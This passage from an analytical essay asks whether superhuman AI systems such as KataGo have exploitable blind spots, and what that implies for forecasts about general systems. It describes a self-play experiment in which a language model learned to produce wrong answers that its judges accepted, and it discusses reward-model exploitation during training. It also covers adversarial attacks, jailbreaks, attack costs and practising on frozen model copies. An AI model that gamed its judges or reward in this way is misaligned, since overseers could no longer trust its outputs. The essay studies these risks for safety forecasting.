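$$r=\begin{cases}1-1.8\,s & \text{if } 0<s<1,\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1.\end{cases}$$

A bug that fails basic checks scores −1. A bug that the repairer fixes one time in ten scores 0.82, so the copy of the model that writes bugs is rewarded for finding what the copy that repairs them does badly. KataGo's self-play has no such incentive. But a bug that the repairer can never fix scores −0.8, so the reward discourages the bug-writer from exploring complete blind spots. The method partly makes up for this by turning failed repairs into new bugs.

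Self-play also narrowed the data. When simply told to insert bugs, the model settled on trivial one-line changes, and the researchers had to steer it towards deleting more code and reversing old edits. They also point out that a model playing only with itself cannot learn anything that is in neither the model nor its environment, which is why they used real software. No one has tested whether the resulting model has gaps that an opponent could exploit.

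In Wei and colleagues' method, the tests determine who succeeded. Without such a check, self-play can reinforce wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026; a different Zhou from the one who studied Nim) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then made the model more likely to give the kind of answer it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, but the share that were correct stayed near 0.20.

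Judges from other model families also accepted some of the model's wrong answers. The table shows how many each judge accepted in one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

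Of all the evidence on language models, this is the most like the ring, because the judges confidently misjudged ordinary answers to ordinary problems. Nobody tampered with the input or used a prompt to make a model break a rule. The attack also needed little training data, since each of the two rounds of training used four answers to each of 128 questions.

This supports the self-play explanation less strongly than it first appears to. Rewarding answers that a judge accepts doesn't correct mistakes the model shares with the judge, just as self-play doesn't teach KataGo to attack a ring that both copies evaluate as safe. But in a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and kept the rest of the training the same. Accuracy rose slightly, while the judge's pass rate stayed about the same and was still far above accuracy.

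But the judges' weakness existed before the self-play began. Llama and Gemma took no part in the training, and Llama already accepted about half of the wrong answers and Gemma about three quarters. Self-play made the model better at producing answers that exploit this weakness. Zhou got a similar result without any training. When a model wrote 16 programs for each problem and a judge chose the one it rated highest, the gap between the judge's approval and the programs' actual success grew from 0.20 to 0.588, while the programs were hardly any better. On this reading, the experiment supports the bounded-agent explanation at least as much as the self-play one, because broadly trained models shared an error that took little effort to exploit.

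A lack of capacity doesn't explain the judges' error, though. Qwen3-4B could solve 93 per cent of the problems on its own. In a sample of 128 problems, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. KataGo's network seems not to have learned how to count a ring's liberties, whereas this judge could solve most of the problems but failed to use that ability when judging.

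The size of the effect also depends on how often the model is wrong. If $q$ is the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, its pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1-q)\,f-q\,m,$$

which can never be more than $1-q$. Zhou kept $q$ low on purpose by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. With reasoning allowed, a similar experiment started from an accuracy of 0.836 and ended with a gap of only 0.086. The effect was also less consistent with a Gemma model in place of Qwen, appearing in three of five runs. The models were small and most of the problems were school mathematics, so the numbers may not carry over to the leading systems.

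A more basic weakness of the comparison with KataGo is that the two failures had different causes. Zhou's self-play went wrong because the reward was wrong, and the judge's pass rate did not climb when an exact check supplied the reward instead. KataGo has always had an exact check, because the rules of Go determine the score at the end of every game. It lacked games in which somebody attacked a ring of stones, and a better judge would not have supplied them. Zhou's model had plenty of its own mistakes to learn from once something marked them correctly.

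## What each explanation implies for forecasts about generally trained superhuman systems

Forecasters have to extrapolate from Go programs, image classifiers and smaller language models to systems that learn from broad data and outperform people in many fields. The two explanations lead to different forecasts.

| | Self-play explanation | Bounded-agent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Where gaps exist | Mainly in skills that the system learned from its own narrow experience | In every hard skill |
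| Cost of finding one | Where the data are broad, about as much as training a rival system | Far less than training the system |
| After repair | Broad enough repairs end the supply | New gaps turn up |

Even if self-play causes the blind spots, generally trained systems could still have them, because developers now train language models partly on problems that the models set themselves. A coding skill learned this way could have gaps like KataGo's even if the model's general knowledge did not.

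Neither explanation settles whether weaker agents could exploit a gap. Amateurs can use the ring because it is one recognisable shape and they have a whole game to set it up. A gap that opened only after an exact sequence of 150 moves would be useless to most people. Tseng and colleagues therefore distinguish three standards that a system might meet or fail independently: it makes no game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, training an attacker against it takes a lot of compute, and it can overcome its weaknesses efficiently by thinking longer.

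### Who expects what

The most explicit forecast comes from FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind much of the work on KataGo. Its *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives a 20 per cent probability that robustness will be solved before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society), 45 per cent that it will be solved only afterwards, and 35 per cent that it will never be solved. This implies an 80 per cent chance that the first such systems will be exploitable. The paper's standard for robustness is lenient, since a system meets it if nobody can in practice exploit it to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers can always trick it into giving them 10 per cent more in a trade.

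The main reason for the pessimism is that, as far as FAR.AI's researchers know, no machine-learning system that does anything non-trivial has ever withstood a well-resourced attack. They model a late solution on cryptography, where codebreakers kept pace with ciphers for many decades before the defenders pulled ahead. AES, a cipher adopted in 2001, still appears secure in practice. The 35 per cent reflects the possibility that attack and defence will keep improving together.

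In the forum discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and co-wrote both papers on attacking KataGo, recalled that about half the people who commented on the project in advance thought such a weakness extremely unlikely, while the other half thought it too obvious to be worth demonstrating. After the team had blocked the passing trick, they considered cancelling the next training run but kept it going because they had idle processors. That run's success convinced Gleave that robustness improves less with scale than he had thought.

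By July 2024 three kinds of defence had failed. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Gleave argues that if researchers can't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, they have little near-term prospect of fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get chatbots to break their rules. Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, is more cautious about what follows for AI in general, and thinks the main lesson is that nobody fully understands today's systems.

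Some people in the forum discussion thought the result mattered much less. One called it "a curiosity at best", because it seemed to exploit a single type of network and more training would almost certainly remove it. Another asked whether the first commenter would bet at a thousand to one that 50 researcher-years of searching would find nothing new. That bet would have lost, because Tseng and colleagues published the gift attack in June 2024, along with the ring attack on a transformer.

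The writer Gwern took the weakness seriously but noted that these networks are small, at around 0.1 billion parameters. Gwern extended Bubeck and Sellke's speculation about photographs to Go, and guessed that removing most such weaknesses might take about 100 billion parameters. On this view, exploits may never disappear but may get harder to find as systems grow.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* sets out an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He calls an agent efficient, relative to a given observer and domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict. The observer cannot predict which way the agent's estimates will be wrong, and cannot think of a strategy that serves the agent's goals better than the one it chose. The idea is modeled on the stock market, where prices are often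 wrong but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction. If an advanced AI were efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, people should not expect to find anything like the ring in it. Yudkowsky does not say that present systems qualify, and according to Arbital, agents with efficient strategies are unknown outside very limited domains.

### Go as a reference class

FAR.AI's inference from Go to other systems needs three premises:

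1. *Easy case*: robustness is easier to achieve in Go than in open-ended tasks.
2. *Real effort*: people tried hard enough to achieve it in Go.
3. *Shared cause*: whatever made the Go programs fail is also present in general systems.

Go looks like an easy case to defend. The attacker has at most a few hundred legal moves, while a chatbot accepts any text. The game is also zero-sum, so a program gives up nothing that matters by improving its worst case. Defending an image classifier, by contrast, usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. FAR.AI gives the example of DiffPure, a defence that lowered accuracy on one set of face photographs from 99.43 to 94 per cent.

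But Go is also unusually unforgiving. The opponent chooses every second move, and the loss of one large group decides the game. Many real tasks leave room to recover from mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a hypothetical self-driving car that circles the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. Attackers can exploit this flaw as often as they like, but the worst result is a late arrival. So open-ended tasks probably give attackers more flaws to exploit than Go does, but exploiting each one may achieve less.

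Experts have a poor record of judging which games are easy. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that real-world games become more transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) as players improve. Yet KataGo beats amateurs and loses to a program that amateurs beat. Researchers who could not foresee this in a closed board game should not be very confident in comparing the difficulty of Go with that of a task as different as running a company.

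Go only weakly supports the premise about real effort. KataGo's designers did not build it to resist attack, and the games used to repair it made up a few tenths of a per cent of its training games. The nine rounds of attack and defence were a more serious attempt, but one research group ran them on a limited budget. Research on images is much better evidence, since thousands of papers have produced only partial protection.

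The two explanations disagree about the premise of a shared cause. KataGo trained only against itself, whereas a language model learns first from millions of writers who disagree with one another, make odd mistakes and describe strange cases, including, by now, the ring attack on KataGo. If training against a single partner caused KataGo's blind spots, Go is a poor guide to such a model's blind spots, except in skills the model later learns from its own output.

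The small size of Go networks gives less reason than it seems to expect that larger, general systems will lack blind spots. Bubeck and Sellke's law relates the number of parameters a model needs for a smooth fit to the amount of data it has to fit, and general models have far more data. Suppose a language model learned from 10 trillion examples, each described by 100 numbers. A smooth fit would then need around $10^{15}$ parameters, almost certainly more than any present model has. The law's assumptions may not hold for text, but a forecaster who uses it to blame KataGo's blind spots on the network's size has to apply it to larger systems too.

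General systems have an advantage over KataGo because they can reason in words and write programs. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that a human judges a capturing race between groups with 23 and 22 liberties by applying a rule, not by looking 23 moves ahead. KataGo may only imitate such rules, though well enough for ordinary games. A system that can write a short program to count each liberty once can avoid miscounting a ring-shaped group, provided that it recognizes the need to. Having an ability doesn't guarantee using it at the right moment, since Zhou's judges could solve most of the problems they were marking and still passed wrong answers.

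Language models are a closer reference class, and two papers from 2026 measure how their resistance to attack changes with size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trains models of different sizes against attacks until no more than 10 per cent of attacks succeed. On a spam-recognition task, the compute this takes grows roughly as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The compute used for the original training grows faster, so the defence falls from about 0.3 per cent of that compute for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest. The exponents on two other tasks are 0.35 and 0.40. This trend favours defenders, but the attack had the same 128 steps against every model, and an attacker whose resources grew along with the models might do better.

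The other paper, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), measures the attacker's effort against three models from the same family, the largest with about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. Breaking the larger models took up to 20 times as much compute with one method and 2.8 times as much with another, while the share of attacks that eventually succeeded stayed about the same. A larger model takes more compute to run, so most of the twentyfold increase may come from running a larger target. If so, the larger model was hardly any harder to fool per attempt.

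Both papers support the forecast that attacks on bigger models will take more compute in absolute terms, but they don't settle whether attacks will also take more compute relative to training. Both study spam and forbidden requests, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would badly misjudge a hard task while trying its best.

### How little the shared evidence moves the odds

People who discuss KataGo's defeats often treat each new one as further support for the explanation they already favour. Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake. Write $B$ for the bounded-agent explanation, $S$ for the self-play explanation and $E$ for a piece of evidence. Then

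$$\frac{P(B\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid S)}.$$

Only the last factor can change the odds. It is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Probability given $S$ | Probability given $B$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack beats KataGo with about a tenth of its training compute | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
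| Other self-taught Go programs have the same blind spot | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| A retrained ring attack beats the repaired KataGo | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 |

The three factors multiply to 0.91, so three newsworthy results would move someone from 50 per cent to 48 per cent confidence in the bounded-agent explanation. Even this small shift may be too large, because multiplying the factors treats the results as independent, and much the same people found them with much the same method.

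Testing a new attack on a strong Go program trained against a large and varied population would be far more informative than another dozen wins against KataGo. Suppose the probability that the attack beats the program with a tenth of its compute is 0.2 under the self-play explanation and 0.8 under the other. If the attack succeeds, the factor is 4 and the 48 per cent rises to 78. If the program holds out, the factor is one quarter and the 48 per cent falls to 18.

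Forecasts about general systems would move less. Say that a future general system has a gap that takes relatively little compute to find with probability 0.9 if the bounded-agent explanation is right, and 0.4 if the self-play explanation is right, since broad data may still be narrow in places. The overall probability is then

$$0.9\,P(B)+0.4\,P(S),$$

which is 64 per cent before the experiment, 79 per cent if the attack succeeds and 49 per cent if it fails. Even a decisive result in Go would leave a great deal of uncertainty, which is an argument for attacking general systems directly.

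### An attack budget for a frontier model

The successful attacks on KataGo used roughly 5 to 14 per cent as much compute as was used to train it. If a frontier model cost a billion dollars to train, an attack using the same share of compute would cost between 50 and 140 million dollars. A government, a large company or a rival developer could afford that, but hardly any criminal group could.

The same share cost little in Go. If a V100 processor rents for a dollar an hour, KataGo's training cost about 381,000 dollars and the original ring attack about 53,000. The hypothetical frontier model would cost about 2,600 times as much to train as KataGo. How much more an attack on it would cost depends on the exponent $a$, which describes how attack cost grows with training.

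| $a$ | Cost of the attack | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 million | 14% |
| 0.5 | $2.7 million | 0.27% |
| 0.05 | $79,000 | 0.008% |

The last row uses the rough value from the image classifiers. None of these figures is a prediction, because nobody has measured $a$ across systems as different as a Go program and a frontier model. But they differ by a factor of almost two thousand depending on $a$, and applying the 14 per cent from Go to another system assumes that $a$ is 1, which requires the most compute of the three cases.

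Whether an attacker finds a blind spot also depends on how many attempts they can make. The ring adversary needed on the order of a million games. An attacker could afford a million attempts against a chatbot that answers in seconds. If each attempt is a long software task that costs 20 dollars, a million attempts would cost 20 million dollars, and whoever runs the model may notice.

All of this is the price of finding an attack. Using one again costs very little. If finding it costs $F$ and each use costs $c$, then $n$ uses cost on average

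$$\frac{F}{n}+c.$$

The 53,000 dollars spent on the ring attack comes to 53 dollars a game over a thousand games and about 5 cents a game over a million. The Go expert on the research team learned the attack and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. A deployed language model also runs as many identical copies, so a trick that works on one works on all of them.

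People may even improve an attack as they pass it on. An experienced Go player in the forum discussion observed that the adversary had memorised the habits of one victim. It often gave up a winning position several times in a game, apparently because that victim never punished such mistakes. People who use the ring close off the opponent's chances once they are winning, and the player thought their version would probably transfer better to other programs.

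### Conditions that matter more than the label

Knowing how a system will be deployed would help a forecaster predict successful attacks more than knowing only which explanation is right. The most important deployment condition is whether the attacker can get a frozen copy of the system, as Wang and colleagues could. A commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* wondered whether a human Go champion would look just as exploitable to someone who could reset the champion's memory after every game.

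Attackers can practise on a frozen copy of any model with downloadable weights. Models available only through a paid service are harder to attack, but Gwern doubted that a company handling billions of words a day would notice someone patiently searching for an exploit. An attacker can also practise on an open model and hope that the attack works on the closed one. Gwern saw an unpleasant asymmetry here, because well-behaved systems that stay fixed and available make the best targets, while a rogue system that kept retraining itself would give attackers no stable copy to practise on.

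A system that can update during an attack can limit how many times an attacker reuses the same exploit. If KataGo's developers had been able to block the ring after five losses, each win would have cost the attacker more than 10,000 dollars instead of a few cents. In the nine-round experiment, defending against a known attack took far less compute than finding one, so quick repair favors the defender. But a system that learns from its opponents also lets them choose some of its training data, and they may use this to plant new errors.

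FAR.AI worries most about attacks that happen during training. Developers often train a language model to satisfy a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict human ratings. If the reward model has gaps, the training procedure will tend to find them because it has full access to the reward model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the forum discussions that this is mostly a matter of efficiency. The reward model only has to be right about the answers that the main model currently gives, and people can correct it as those answers change, so gaps would mean that developers need human ratings more often.

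Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary training on human ratings, but thought that the number of extra ratings might be enormous. It could grow exponentially if people had to correct nearly every exploit separately, but only linearly if the reward model generalised well from each correction. KataGo's trouble with rings suggests that good generalisation isn't guaranteed. The argument also assumes that people can recognise bad answers, so it fails on tasks too complex for them to judge. Gleave suggested returning the main model to an earlier state whenever people find an exploit, then repeating the training from there with the corrected reward model. It would then never keep what it learned from the exploit.

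The best protection is output that somebody can check before relying on it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, 2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks.

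Claude may well have blind spots in mathematics. They could have made it search useless paths or miss a much shorter proof, but the checker would still have rejected any false step. Readers can therefore accept the result without trusting Claude's judgement. They still have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, but checking the statement is a far smaller job than reading the proof.

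Go also has an exact check, since the rules determine who won, but it comes after the game, when the moves can't be taken back. Mathematicians can discard a failed proof and try again. Checking therefore protects against gaps only when a wrong output does no harm before it is checked, which is the case for proofs and much software but not for driving, negotiation or trading. The check must also be sound, because a system trained to satisfy a faulty checker will probably learn to exploit the fault, as Zhou's model did with its judges.

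### Models of AI as an ideal rational agent

People who argue about advanced AI often treat it as an ideal agent that always picks the best available means to its ends. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* uses a 2015 chess engine as an example. If the engine makes a move that looks poor, a human should conclude that the move is better than it looks, because people can no longer detect any systematic departure from winning moves without a machine's help.

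Players used KataGo for years after its release in 2019 without exploiting its misjudgment of ring-shaped groups, so most of them had good reason to treat it as efficient. Then another program found the weakness, and an amateur who had watched a few of its games could point to a doomed ring and predict that KataGo's estimate was far too high. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked was frozen, so only people's knowledge had changed. So when nobody can see an agent's errors, that is weak evidence that a search would not find them.

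A reader of Arbital offered a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient. It would correct any bias it knew of and predict its remaining errors better than humans could, so humans could never know of an error it had missed. KataGo does not meet the second condition, because it is worse than the amateur at predicting its own mistakes about rings, even though it is a far better player. Another comment on the page rests on the assumption that a program must be efficient at chess to play it at a superhuman level. KataGo's mistakes about rings refute the equivalent claim for Go.

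The idea is easier to defend for general systems. Yudkowsky argues that an advanced agent could use any reasoning that a human could use to predict its error, and then correct for it. KataGo can't do this because it can't read an article about rings or adopt the amateur's reasoning. A system that can do both should lose any weakness that people have described publicly, at least if it recognises the situation in time. It might keep weaknesses that no one has described yet, and still make errors when it acts too quickly to apply what it knows.

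The ideal-agent model is still a sensible default for predicting ordinary behaviour. If a person can think of a better plan in five minutes, it is unwise to bet that a highly capable system will overlook it. This default is much less reliable when someone has had months to search a frozen copy of the system for mistakes. A safety argument that assumes a trusted system cannot be fooled under those conditions needs separate support.

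It would also be unwise to count on gaps as a defence against a hostile system. One objection on Arbital is that the danger never depended on efficiency, since a system can do great harm by being better than people in some ways. KataGo beats everybody who doesn't know a trick. It is unclear whether people could have found the ring without a machine. One participant in the forum discussion estimated that a hundred good players testing a thousand ideas would have found it in ten weeks. Gwern replied that enthusiasts had experimented with open Go programs for about six years without finding it, and that automated searches regularly find software bugs that generations of human reviewers missed. Against a hostile system, people would have to find the gap without a copy to practise on, and might get only one chance to use it.
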